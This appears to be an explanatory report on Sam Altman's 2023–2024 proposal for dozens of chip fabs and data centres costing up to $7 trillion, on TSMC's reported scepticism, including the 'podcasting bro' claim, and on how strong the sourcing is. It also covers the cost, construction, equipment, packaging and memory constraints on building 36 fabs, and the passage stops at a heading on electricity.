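# Sam Altman's trillion-dollar chip factory proposal and TSMC's reported reaction

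## What did Altman propose, and why?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. From late 2023 he asked investors, governments and chipmakers to join in a worldwide expansion of chip factories and data centres, with a cost estimated at up to $7 trillion in 2024 press reports. Altman wanted Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, to build and run many of the factories. According to the New York Times, TSMC executives found the idea absurd and took to calling him a "podcasting bro". Most of what outsiders know about the proposal comes from anonymous sources who described private talks to reporters.

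### Fabs, foundries and AI chips

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer carries many chips, and the industry measures a fab's output in wafers per month. Reporters use "fab" for a single building, a phase of construction or a whole site, so counts of fabs may not be comparable. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

AI chips are processors built or adapted for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia designs them but owns no fabs, so TSMC makes them. A further step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor to memory chips to form a working AI chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design chips and pay others to manufacture them, because building and maintaining fabs costs far more, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network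 of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI got much of its compute, or computing power, from Microsoft, whose $10 billion investment in 2023 came in large part as cloud services, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft bought chips from Nvidia, which bought them from TSMC. *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star* (Nover) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 85% of the market for generative-AI chips, with a single H100 selling for about $40,000.

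Most of a fab's cost is capital expenditure on buildings and equipment. The owner has to recover that cost even when utilisation, the share of the fab's capacity in use, is low. A foundry therefore wants to be confident of orders years ahead before it builds. Alexis Serfaty of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Nover that chipmaking is prone to gluts of demand and chokepoints in supply, and that having OpenAI as a built-in customer would help a new chipmaker.

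### From Tigris to $7 trillion

In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman (he returned within a week), Bloomberg reported that he had been travelling in the Middle East to raise money for a chip company code-named Tigris. According to the article, which Fortune ran as *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), he wanted Tigris to make Tensor Processing Units, chips specialised for heavy AI workloads, to undercut Nvidia and lower the cost of running ChatGPT. He had spoken to the Japanese investor SoftBank, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala about Tigris and a separate AI gadget, and sought tens of billions of dollars for the two together. Tigris did not yet exist as a company, and Bloomberg's sources had not yet mentioned factories.

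In January 2024, Ludlow and colleagues reported that the money would go towards a global network of fabs, which Altman would set up with leading chip manufacturers. Talks with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had centred on $8 billion to $10 billion. One state-of-the-art fab can cost tens of billions, so G42's share would not have paid for even the first. That month the Financial Times reported that Altman was discussing a partnership with TSMC to make the chips, in a story that The Irish Times ran as *OpenAI's Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture*. The story also named Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, who chairs G42 and an $800 billion state investment fund and is the brother and national security adviser of the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

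The trillion-dollar figures first appeared on 8 February 2024, in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips and AI*. Its opening paragraphs, as copied by the Lifeboat Foundation, attribute a cost of "several trillion dollars" to people familiar with the matter, and the range of $5 trillion to $7 trillion to just one of them. Readers took this to mean that Altman was raising $7 trillion for his own company. A week later, The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* corrected this, reporting that Altman had privately described the figure as the total that all participants would have to invest over a period of years, in land and power for data centres as well as chipmaking. This makes the number less outlandish but much vaguer, since some of that money would presumably have gone into data centres whether or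 not Altman's venture went ahead.

The fullest account came in September 2024 from Cade Metz and Tripp Mickle of the New York Times, who drew on nine people close to the discussions. The Oman Observer ran it in syndication as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Soon after he began fundraising, Altman visited TSMC's headquarters and told executives that his vision would take $7 trillion, many years and 36 semiconductor plants, plus more data centres. He also met with Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. In the spring, OpenAI executives went to Tokyo with a plan for data centres powered by nuclear plants that Japan had shut after the Fukushima disaster, and one official laughed at the request for 5 gigawatts. In Germany, they explored a data centre in the North Sea that would draw 7 gigawatts from offshore wind.

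### Who would pay, build and buy

In the original plan, Metz and Mickle wrote, the UAE would pay for several chipmaking plants at up to $43 billion each. Much of the wider funding could be debt raised over several years, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's Sam Altman seeking $7 trillion to solve the global chip shortage*, which summarised the Journal's story. None of the money was for OpenAI itself. Investors, chipmakers and power companies were all to contribute, according to a passage from the Journal in HITB's *Sam Altman seeking trillions for AI chip fabrication from UAE, others*.

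TSMC would then build and operate the fabs for a fee. The Journal described plans for dozens of fabs within a few years, according to the AFP summary in eNCA's *OpenAI chief looking to raise trillions to reshape semiconductor sector*. Intel and Samsung were other possible partners. With somebody else paying for construction, TSMC's manufacturing costs would fall and Nvidia could sell more chips, which OpenAI and other companies would install in new data centres. Tigris was supposed to compete with Nvidia, but the plan the Times described ten months later would help Nvidia sell more chips.

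OpenAI would buy the chips. The Financial Times called it the venture's "primary customer" and the Journal a "significant customer". The plan depended on OpenAI's promise to buy, because lenders would be repaid only if the fabs stayed busy. But OpenAI was a weak guarantor in 2024. Metz and Mickle put its yearly sales at a little over $3 billion and its yearly spending at about $7 billion, so any large order would have depended on money it had not yet raised. Gulf funding was also limited. According to Circuit's *Talking Chips* (2024), MGX, the investment company that Abu Dhabi launched in March 2024 and that held talks with Altman, hoped to reach $100 billion in assets within a few years, which is one seventieth of $7 trillion.

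The reports disagree on where the fabs would be built. Bloomberg's sources described a global network. The Journal's sources said preferably the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure*. Metz and Mickle wrote of factories and data centres "across the globe, including in the Middle East", but they specifically placed only data centres in the UAE, because the country had electricity to spare. Altman may have changed the planned locations for different audiences or over the year, but the reports don't establish this.

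It is less clear who would have owned the venture. Tigris would have been at least somewhat separate from OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Before he was fired, OpenAI's Altman sought billions for AI chip venture*, and Altman pitched it to investors who could not buy into OpenAI. In January the Financial Times could not establish whether the venture would be an OpenAI subsidiary or an independent company. The Journal's report left it unclear whether the money would fund new factories or go to existing chipmakers. By September Metz and Mickle were describing a "loose federation" of companies, and found it unclear who would provide the money, who would receive it and what they would build.

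### Altman's reasons

Altman expected the shortage of AI chips to last. He had said repeatedly that OpenAI could not get enough of them, and people familiar with his thinking told Ludlow and colleagues that he wanted the industry to act at once so that supply would be sufficient near the end of the decade. Fabs take years to build, so work on them has to start well before the chips are needed. He made a broader public case in February 2024, when he wrote on X that the world needed more fab capacity, energy and data centres than anyone was planning, and that building them was critical to economic competitiveness.

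In private, Altman compared data centres with electricity. As electricity became more widely available, people found better ways of using it, and he hoped the same would happen with AI as compute became abundant. The comparison implies that demand grows with supply. If so, forecasts based on today's uses will always be too low, and a fab that looks surplus will eventually fill up. A foundry that has to keep its utilisation high would want stronger evidence of future demand.

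Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also expected heavy spending on computing. The same week that The Information explained the $7 trillion figure, he predicted $1 trillion of new data centres within four or five years, though he joked that $7 trillion would apparently buy all the GPUs. OpenAI also wanted cheaper chips and less dependence on one supplier. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group told the Times that Altman was "thinking about how OpenAI remains relevant".

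### The UAE and China

Officials in Washington worried more about who was paying for the plan than about its size. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to consider sanctions on G42 over its dealings with blacklisted Chinese companies, including Huawei. Some White House officials and congressional leaders feared that AI infrastructure in the UAE could give China indirect access to important technology. Sihao Huang of the RAND Corporation pointed to evidence that some Emirati universities had worked with Chinese universities linked to the military. The US government also had ways to block such deals. Exporting certain chips to the UAE required a licence, and in 2018, as Nover noted, the Trump administration had blocked the sale of the chip designer Qualcomm to Broadcom, then based in Singapore, on national security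 grounds.

Altman told potential partners that he could not proceed without US government approval, according to Business Standard's *Sam Altman seeks US govt nod for AI chip manufacturing venture* (2024), and he took the plan to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. At the White House in September 2024, he argued that if the United States did not work with the UAE, China would.

That is a fair point about Emirati loyalties, but it does not address the fear of a back door, since technology could also leak through a friendly UAE. G42 addressed that fear more directly by selling its stakes in Chinese companies, as Global Finance's *Altman Ups AI Arms Race* reported. Washington eventually relaxed its position, and in November 2025 it approved the sale to G42 of chips equal in computing power to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements",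 according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Selling the UAE finished chips under these conditions is still a much smaller step than giving it a leading role in making them.

### A conflict with OpenAI's own safety argument

People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI complained instead that the plan seemed to contradict Altman's own reasoning from a year earlier. In February 2023, he had set out OpenAI's thinking in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He thought a slow "takeoff" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors would be safer because it would leave time to solve safety problems and adapt. He added that it might become important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased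 the compute used for new models.

He also argued for building AGI soon to avoid what he called a compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than AI developers are yet using. If developers reach AGI when chips are cheap and plentiful, they can scale it up and run vast numbers of copies almost at once, which they cannot do while chips are scarce. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* went further, suggesting that after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

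The day after the Journal's story, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that if scarce chips keep takeoff slow, a campaign to end the scarcity would speed it up. Altman had also argued that safety research and more capable models advance together, but Lovely did not think this justified the chip plan: "Making compute cheaper speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding." Lovely did not expect Altman to raise $7 trillion, but estimated that even one per cent of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment.

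Lovely asked Altman to say whether he had changed his mind. The closest Altman came to answering was a post on X that weekend, which was aimed at critics in general and did not address overhang. In the post, quoted in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024), he wrote that you can "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why "we are going [to] fail".

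Others tried to defend the plan on safety grounds in the LessWrong thread under *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. One commenter argued that spending heavily now makes progress gradual, whereas holding back leads to a sudden catch-up later. Another replied that not every step that hastens AGI can make progress more gradual. If a century of progress happened overnight, for example, AGI would come sooner and takeoff would be extremely fast. This commenter said the effect depends on which bottleneck stands between the present and dangerous AI, and that anyone who thinks it is chips should want to relieve it last. The first commenter partly conceded, saying they had perhaps got "carried away".

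A third participant, who worked on AI hardware, had a better defence, arguing that an overhang consists of idle capacity, whereas new AI chips would go straight into clusters where developers would learn from each increase in scale. The chips would also be specialised for current kinds of model and might not suit a very different one. This argument has some force, but chips running chatbots can be reassigned, at least to a system of similar design, so a larger installed stock would still make more computing power available for a sudden advance. Lovely's objection holds for anyone who accepts the reasoning of the 2023 essay, which Altman himself had published.

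### The retreat to American data centres

All nine of the Times's sources said that by September 2024 Altman had cut his ambition to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI denied ever having considered a multitrillion-dollar project. It now planned to win over the US government by helping to build data centres in the United States first.

At the White House that month, Altman presented an OpenAI study titled "Infrastructure Is Destiny". It called for data centres that would each cost $100 billion, about twenty times as much as the most powerful ones then running, hold 2 million AI chips and use 5 gigawatts of electricity. He told officials that such projects could create as many as 500,000 jobs. Talks with the UAE, the chipmakers and the Commerce Department continued. But taken by itself, the data-centre proposal would have brought TSMC orders for millions more chips without paying for any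 of the fab capacity needed to make them.

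## How did TSMC react, and how reliable are the reports?

C.C. Wei, who was TSMC's chief executive when Altman visited in late 2023, gave the company's clearest public reaction on 4 June 2024, the day he also became chairman. *New TSMC chairman CC Wei brands OpenAI's Sam Altman 'too aggressive'* (Tom's Hardware, 2024) reports that the columnist Tim Culpan asked him about Altman's plans to build fabs for AI chips. "Sam Altman, he's too aggressive, too aggressive for me to believe," Wei replied. *TSMC says it has discussed moving fabs out of Taiwan* (Hung, Cherney and Blanchard, Reuters, 2024) quotes him in slightly different words with the same meaning.

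Wei probably used "aggressive" in the business sense, to mean that Altman's plan assumed too much growth. He didn't say whether he doubted the number of fabs, the timetable or the demand for chips. He did confirm that TSMC and OpenAI had talked.

That September, TSMC spokesman Will Moss was more diplomatic. He told the New York Times that the company was open to discussions about expanding chipmaking but was focused on its existing projects and had "no new investment plans to disclose at this time". The Oman Observer's version of Metz and Mickle's article includes no comment from him on the "podcasting bro" nickname.

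Morris Chang, who founded TSMC and retired as its chairman in 2018, had also expressed disbelief, though he didn't name Altman. In February 2024, around the opening of TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, he said customers who wanted AI chips were no longer asking for tens of thousands of wafers but telling him, "We need three fabs, five fabs, 10 fabs." He could "hardly believe that one", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC founder says unnamed customers want 10 new fabs*, which relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. TechPowerUp also covered the appearance.

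Chang, TSMC's founder, expected the real demand to lie somewhere between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs. TSMC's largest fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, so if Chang meant monthly output, the top of his range was around a hundred times the bottom. Tom's Hardware suggested that requests like these might explain the rumours about Altman's plan. But OpenAI had no chips of its own in production and was not yet a TSMC customer in the usual sense, so Chang may well have been talking about other companies. His remark is good evidence that he distrusted the AI industry's forecasts, but only weak evidence of what Altman asked for.

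### The request for three dozen fabs

The figure of three dozen fabs comes from the same Reuters article that quoted Wei. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in 2023 Altman had discussed a partnership with TSMC to build roughly that many. The source said the talks were cordial, but TSMC officials made clear that Altman wanted too many fabs. The officials feared they could not keep that many running at the necessary 80% of capacity or more.

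The article adds that TSMC's projections at the time did not show enough demand for "more than 30 new fabs". This sentence cites no source of its own and is ambiguous. "More than 30" probably refers loosely to Altman's three dozen, and TSMC's own forecast was probably much lower, since Metz and Mickle wrote that adding even a few plants would have been "incredibly risky" because of the money involved. Taken literally, however, the sentence would allow TSMC to have expected demand for 25 or even 30 new fabs, which would make Altman only a little more optimistic than the company.

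Other outlets lost some of this detail when they repeated the story. BusinessLIVE's *TSMC says moving plants out of Taiwan impossible* (2024), a shortened version of the Reuters article, kept the 80% but dropped the sentence about 30 fabs. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's chip plans were 'too aggressive' for TSMC* reported that TSMC had declined, "saying" that the number was too high and that it feared low utilisation. This was one anonymous person's account of a private meeting, but readers would take it for a company statement, perhaps by Wei himself.

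The number of fabs is better supported than the reason given for TSMC's refusal. According to eNCA, The Wall Street Journal reported "dozens" of fabs in February 2024, four months before the Reuters article. In September, two people told the Times the number was 36. Three news organisations reported similar numbers over seven months, but the reports may not be independent, because all the sources were anonymous and one person could have spoken to more than one reporter.

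Altman had already responded in general terms to the fear of idle fabs in a March 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said the market for AI chips differs from the market for phone chips. By his rough estimate, phone makers need 3 billion main processors a year, and a chipmaker that produced 30 billion would not sell ten times as many, because most people want only one phone. As in his private comparison with electricity, he expected people to use far more compute if it became cheap. He would then have an AI read his email all day, whereas at a very high price people might use it only for problems like curing cancer.

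On this view, it makes no sense to forecast demand for AI chips without naming a price. That is a reasonable criticism of a fixed forecast, but it only partly answers TSMC, because lower prices might fill the fabs without earning enough to pay for them.

### "Podcasting bro"

The nickname has much weaker sourcing. Metz and Mickle attributed their account of Altman's visit, including the $7 trillion and the 36 plants, to "two people briefed on the conversation". Only one of the two told them that TSMC's executives had started calling Altman a "podcasting bro". "Briefed" suggests that they heard about the conversation from others and may not have been in the room. The article doesn't identify their employers or specify which executives used the nickname or how many did.

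The nickname suggests someone who talks confidently on podcasts about an industry he doesn't know. Metz and Mickle noted that Altman had never before visited one of these multibillion-dollar plants, which would fit that description. The Reuters source described the talks as cordial, but people at TSMC could have been polite to Altman and still laughed about him afterwards.

Later coverage made the sourcing look stronger than it was. The Times attributed only OpenAI's wider campaign and Altman's later retreat to all nine of its sources. heise online's *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others* said the nine had confirmed a set of details, including the 36 factories. It also said Altman had asked TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and others for the 36, with some to be in the Middle East. The Times had given the number only in its account of the TSMC visit and had not divided it among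 companies or regions.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as podcasting bro* introduced a different error, reporting that national security concerns had cut short the talks in South Korea. The Times reported that Altman had run into such concerns, but that talks with chipmakers were continuing.

In the most misleading version, Altman asked for 36 fabs that would cost $7 trillion. A user named soAsian posted it on the forum of SemiWiki, a chip industry website, in *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as 'podcasting bro'*. At $7 trillion for 36, each fab would cost about $194 billion, more than four times the Times's highest figure of $43 billion. At $43 billion each, 36 fabs would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the $7 trillion must have been for other things, such as the data centres.

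One reply in the SemiWiki thread rejected the claim that TSMC had used the nickname: "TSMC would never call anyone a podcasting Bro so I call BS here." The writer said that TSMC's executives were about his age, that he would never use such a phrase, and that it was hard to see how anyone would say it in Mandarin. The reply is probably by Daniel Nenni, SemiWiki's founder and a co-author of a book on the chip industry, because a later post, apparently by the same person, describes typing "my name" into ChatGPT and reproduces a profile of Nenni.

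If the poster was Nenni, he knows the industry well, and another participant in the thread also doubted that TSMC executives would talk like this. But neither claimed to know what anyone at TSMC had said. The point about Mandarin is weak, because TSMC's senior managers also work in English (Wei has a doctorate from Yale) and the source may have been translating or paraphrasing. Quite possibly, one or two people made a joke, and the source or the reporters described it as a habit of "TSMC's executives" in general.

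### What Altman and OpenAI denied

OpenAI did not at first dispute the multitrillion-dollar figure. When the Journal published its story in February 2024, the company told the paper only that it had held "productive discussions" about increasing the supply of chips, energy and data centres, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Intel’s Pat Gelsinger defend big spending on AI*.

On 21 February, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, raised the $7 trillion figure with Altman on stage in San Jose. Accounts of the reply differ. Fierce Electronics reported that Altman denied having said it and quoted him as saying, "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess." The Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2024), wrote that he "dodged" the question. It reported that he said the "kernel of truth" was that the world would need many more chips for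 AI, and then added, "We are not in a place where we have numbers yet." GamesBeat reported him as saying that if he corrected every mistake in the media, he would have no time to do his job. These replies sound like a denial, but in none of the quoted remarks does Altman say that he never gave anyone the figure.

His denial the following month was firmer but narrower. "I never said, like, 'We're raising $7 trillion,'" he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and he called the story misinformation. Fridman reminded him that he had joked online about making it eight. In September, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois gave Metz and Mickle the broadest denial: "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." She said that building the world's AI infrastructure could cost everyone together trillions of dollars over several decades, but that OpenAI itself was exploring projects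 on the scale of hundreds of billions.

These denials are mostly about a different total from the one the Times reported. Altman and Bourgeois denied that OpenAI would raise or spend trillions, while the Times's two sources said Altman told TSMC what his whole vision would cost. The Information also described the figure as a total for all participants. Altman could have named the figure in Taiwan and still have truthfully told Fridman that he wasn't raising it.

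Some of the conflict remains. If Altman gave TSMC a cost and a number of plants in late 2023, it is hard to see how he could have had no numbers in February 2024, unless he meant no final ones. The time spans also differ. An investment over "several decades" is a much less startling proposal than dozens of fabs within a few years, which is what the Journal reported.

Bourgeois's "nor have we ever" is the hardest part to accept, because all nine of the Times's sources described a retreat from a larger plan. Both accounts can be true only if "considering" excludes a plan that OpenAI designed and promoted but others would pay for. No one denied in these statements that Altman had asked for 36 fabs.

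A commenter in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI wants to raise 5-7 trillion* guessed that the number was a sales tactic meant to make a smaller request look modest. If so, that would explain why Altman might use the figure in private and disown it in public.

At the same Intel conference, Raimondo, the commerce secretary, described her recent discussions with Altman and other AI executives. "The volume of chips they say they need is mind-boggling," she said, according to Newsday. She gave no figure and was not speaking of Altman alone, but her on-the-record account makes it harder to believe that anonymous sources invented the scale of his ambition.

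### From best to least supported

1. TSMC and OpenAI held talks, and Wei found Altman too aggressive to believe. Wei said so himself, in public.
2. Altman proposed about three dozen fabs. This rests on one source for Hung and colleagues and two for Metz and Mickle, and fits the Journal's earlier "dozens".
3. Altman put the cost of the whole worldwide effort at about $7 trillion. The Times's two sources and The Information support this, but it ranks below the number of fabs because Altman said publicly that he had no numbers. The figure was also famous by September 2024, so the Times's sources could have absorbed it from the press.
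4. TSMC refused because it feared that it could not keep the fabs 80% full. Only one anonymous source gave this reason, though it is a natural one for a foundry and is consistent with Wei's disbelief.
5. TSMC's executives called Altman a "podcasting bro". This comes from one anonymous person, probably at second hand, and nobody has confirmed it by name.
6. Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for OpenAI. None of the sources said this, and it conflicts with both his own denial and The Information's account.

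## What stands in the way of building 36 chip factories?

At $43 billion each, the New York Times's upper figure, 36 plants would cost about $1.55 trillion, or 22% of Altman's $7 trillion. At $20 billion each, they would cost $720 billion, or about 10%. At the higher price, the remaining $5.45 trillion would pay for 54 of the $100 billion data centres that OpenAI proposed to the White House in September 2024. Together, those data centres would hold about 108 million AI chips and draw about 270 gigawatts. Altman may have had a different mix in mind, but data centres probably made up more of the cost than chip plants.

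The chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson calculated in *Sam Altman's $7T play to save the semiconductor industry* that $7 trillion was about 300 times the cost of one very large fab. He concluded that Altman was more likely to buy the companies he needed than to build his own. However, the talks that reporters described were about partnerships with chipmakers, not takeovers.

Even without the data centres, 36 plants at $43 billion each would have cost nearly three years of worldwide chip sales. Those sales were $527 billion in 2023, and sales of chipmaking equipment were about $100 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by the technology news site Slashdot. TSMC's capital expenditure budget for 2024 was $28 billion to $32 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, TSMC would have needed about 50 years to pay for the plants, or 24 years if each cost $20 billion. Its 2026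 budget is twice as large, at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but paying for the plants would still take 25 years at the higher price and nearly 12 at the lower.

### What counts as a fab

These sums depend on what Altman meant by a plant. TSMC uses a broad definition. At a company forum in May 2024, a TSMC fab director said that the company had built an average of five fabs a year in 2022 and 2023 and was building seven in 2024, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Says Tripling 3nm Capacity This Year Still Not Enough* (2024). The seven were three fabs, two packaging plants and two overseas facilities. If the director was counting plants started each year, 36 would take about five years at the 2024 pace. On this count Altman's number was ambitious but not absurd, and by October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 plants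 under way.

The industry also uses "fab" for much larger facilities. Tom's Hardware used "gigafab" for one of TSMC's 100,000-wafer plants, which can cost well over $20 billion. But Wu (2025), in *TSMC flags delays in Japan after 'warm' talks with Trump*, used it for a complex of six factories like the one TSMC is building in Arizona. If Altman meant 36 such complexes, he was asking for 216 factories.

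TSMC's Arizona site gives an idea of the cost of building 36 factories. According to Focus Taiwan, by January 2026 TSMC had committed $65 billion to three fabs there, about $21.7 billion each, and another $100 billion to three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. At $165 billion per site, 36 such sites would cost about $5.9 trillion, most of Altman's $7 trillion.

The match is probably a coincidence. Metz and Mickle put the cost of a plant at no more than $43 billion, about a quarter of the Arizona total and roughly the price of two of the first three fabs there. If their figure is right, Altman's proposed plants would have been much smaller than a six-factory complex.

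### Why a half-empty fab loses money

For illustration, suppose a fab costs $20 billion and can process 30,000 wafers a month, and its owner writes off the cost over five years. The owner then has to recover $4 billion a year, no matter how many wafers customers order.

| Utilisation | Wafers a year | Capital cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360,000 | $11,100 |
| 80% | 288,000 | $13,900 |
| 50% | 180,000 | $22,200 |

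When a fab runs at 80% of capacity, the lowest level TSMC's officials reportedly wanted, each wafer's share of the fab's cost is 25% higher than at full capacity. At 50%, it is twice as high. Wages, chemicals and electricity are additional costs. The owner can rarely pass the extra cost on to customers, because fabs tend to have unused capacity when demand is weak and customers can bargain.

Five years seems about right as the time TSMC takes to write off its equipment. In April 2026, an analyst at Bank of America noted that production on TSMC's 3-nanometre process had begun in late 2022 and said some of the equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027. (Processes with smaller numbers are newer and pack more circuitry onto a chip.) Wendell Huang, TSMC's chief financial officer, didn't dispute this and said margins on earlier processes had generally been very high once the equipment was written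 off, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Buildings last longer than machines, so the example somewhat overstates the yearly cost of a real fab.

A fab is therefore most profitable in its later years, provided it still has customers. In February 2024 Tom's Hardware doubted that AI chip designers would still be customers by then, because they typically use a process for two or three years and then move to a newer one. A foundry that built advanced fabs for the AI boom could lose these customers before it had finished paying for the fabs.

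So far, demand for TSMC's older processes has held up. In April 2026, more than three years after 3-nanometre production began, TSMC was building new fabs for it, although the company does not normally add capacity once a process has reached its planned size. It was also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, so machines bought for one process can be reused for a newer one. But this happened during a severe shortage. In a glut, customers could all move to the newest process and leave the older fabs empty.

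### Why TSMC would worry about fabs it had not paid for

If the UAE and other investors had paid for the plants, they would have borne the $4 billion a year in the example. The reports don't explain why TSMC would still have feared low utilisation. The reasons below are inferences, some based on the company's later statements.

TSMC would have had to supply the engineers to start up and run the 36 new plants, and those engineers could not have worked on its own plants. It would probably also have earned less from fees for operating another company's plants than from selling chips made in its own.

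Empty fabs could also have pushed down chip prices across the industry. Once investors have spent $20 billion on a fab, they gain from any order that more than covers materials, power and wages, even if they never recover the $20 billion. A government that wanted to show its new fabs were in use might accept even less. TSMC's own fabs would then have had to compete with fabs that TSMC had built and was running for other owners.

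The plan also relied heavily on one customer, OpenAI, which in 2024 was spending more than twice what it earned. If OpenAI had failed to pay for the output of dozens of dedicated fabs, there might not have been enough other buyers. In July 2026, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC had become too dependent on its five largest customers. He replied, "No, that's not our concern," and said many new companies were entering the AI industry. But TSMC could not meet demand at the time, so it could have sold any one customer's share to others.

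Wei was also wary of customers' forecasts in general. He said on the same call that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." This is probably because several companies may each expect to win the same business, which makes their combined forecast impossible even if they are all sincere. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand and checks that data centres are being built, so that its chips don't end up in storage. Even with these checks, Wei said in January 2026 that he was "also very nervous" about investing $52 billion to $56 billion that year, according to 3DTested. Altman's plants would have cost at least 13 times that amount.

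### Construction time and staff

The plants would have taken years to build even with more money. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts." In July he gave a longer figure of five to seven years, which includes developing a new manufacturing process. If TSMC had agreed to Altman's plan in late 2023 and started at once with an existing process, the first fabs would have reached full production between late 2026 and late 2028.

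TSMC builds fabs fastest in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in the south of the island, and said it expected volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. That would take less than two years, but TSMC already has a cluster of fabs in Tainan and knows the process well. Its first Arizona fab took more than four years, from the announcement in May 2020 to commercial production in the last quarter of 2024. Builders had finished the second Arizona fab by April 2026, but TSMC doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027 because it still has to install and test the equipment.

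Skilled workers are scarce too. In June 2025, Wei said he had told President Trump that a shortage of them would make it "very, very difficult" to spend $100 billion on the Arizona site within five years. That is $20 billion a year, whereas building Altman's 36 plants over ten years, at $43 billion each, would have meant spending about $155 billion a year. Spreading the work over several countries would have eased the shortage of construction workers, but each new site would still have needed experienced TSMC staff to start it up.

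Local conditions can also delay a single plant. TSMC delayed its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, after workers at the first clogged the roads so badly that a 10-to-15-minute drive took almost an hour. Wu noted that getting the land to widen roads in Japan can take years or even decades. In 2024, TSMC planned to start production at the second fab in 2027. It now plans to start in 2028, although it has also switched the fab to a more advanced process.

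### Lithography machines

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. TSMC had 65% of the world's EUV machines by May 2024, according to TrendForce, so Altman's fabs would have had to compete mainly with TSMC's for new ones. ASML can increase production only slowly. An analyst on TSMC's July 2026 call said that ASML had announced the day before an increase in EUV capacity for 2028.

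Demand for equipment of all kinds has risen faster than TSMC expected. In September 2026, senior TSMC executive Hou Yung-ching said the company's estimate of its equipment needs for the year had grown to 1.5 times the original figure within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, according to 东方财富网's *台积电：同时盖20座晶圆厂也不够应付AI需求* (2026). In July, Huang said he foresaw no bottleneck to TSMC's expansion because the company planned with its suppliers well in advance. By October he was calling equipment supply tight, though he kept the year's budget unchanged.

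Equipment makers have barely kept up with TSMC's plans, and Altman's plan would have added to that demand. If half of the $1.55 trillion had gone to equipment, the order would have equalled nearly eight years of worldwide equipment sales at the 2023 level.

### Packaging and memory

Besides advanced packaging, each AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. More processor fabs would have helped only if the supply of packaging and memory had grown too.

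In May 2024 TSMC expected its capacity for CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI chips, to grow by more than 60% a year from 2022 to 2026, or more than sixfold in total. Yet in July 2026 Wei said that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". His remark deserves some weight because he was admitting that TSMC was holding its customers back. He also welcomed competing packaging technology, because customers who could package their chips elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC.

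TSMC doesn't make high-bandwidth memory, so it could not have solved that problem alone. The main suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron. In November 2026 SK Hynix had sold all its output through 2029 and Samsung through 2027, according to the newsletter *AI: TSMC, the 'Fed of AI', Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026). The newsletter called memory the tightest bottleneck in AI hardware for over a year and cited a forecast by the chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent company, that shortages of more than 20% would last until at least 2030. SK benefits when customers expect a shortage and order early, so his forecast may be too high.

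Altman also visited Samsung and SK Hynix, which both make memory, so he seems to have understood that he needed memory as well as processors. But most accounts of the 36 plants leave out how many, if any, would have made memory. If all of them had made processors, many of those processors couldn't have been used until more memory was available.

### Electricity

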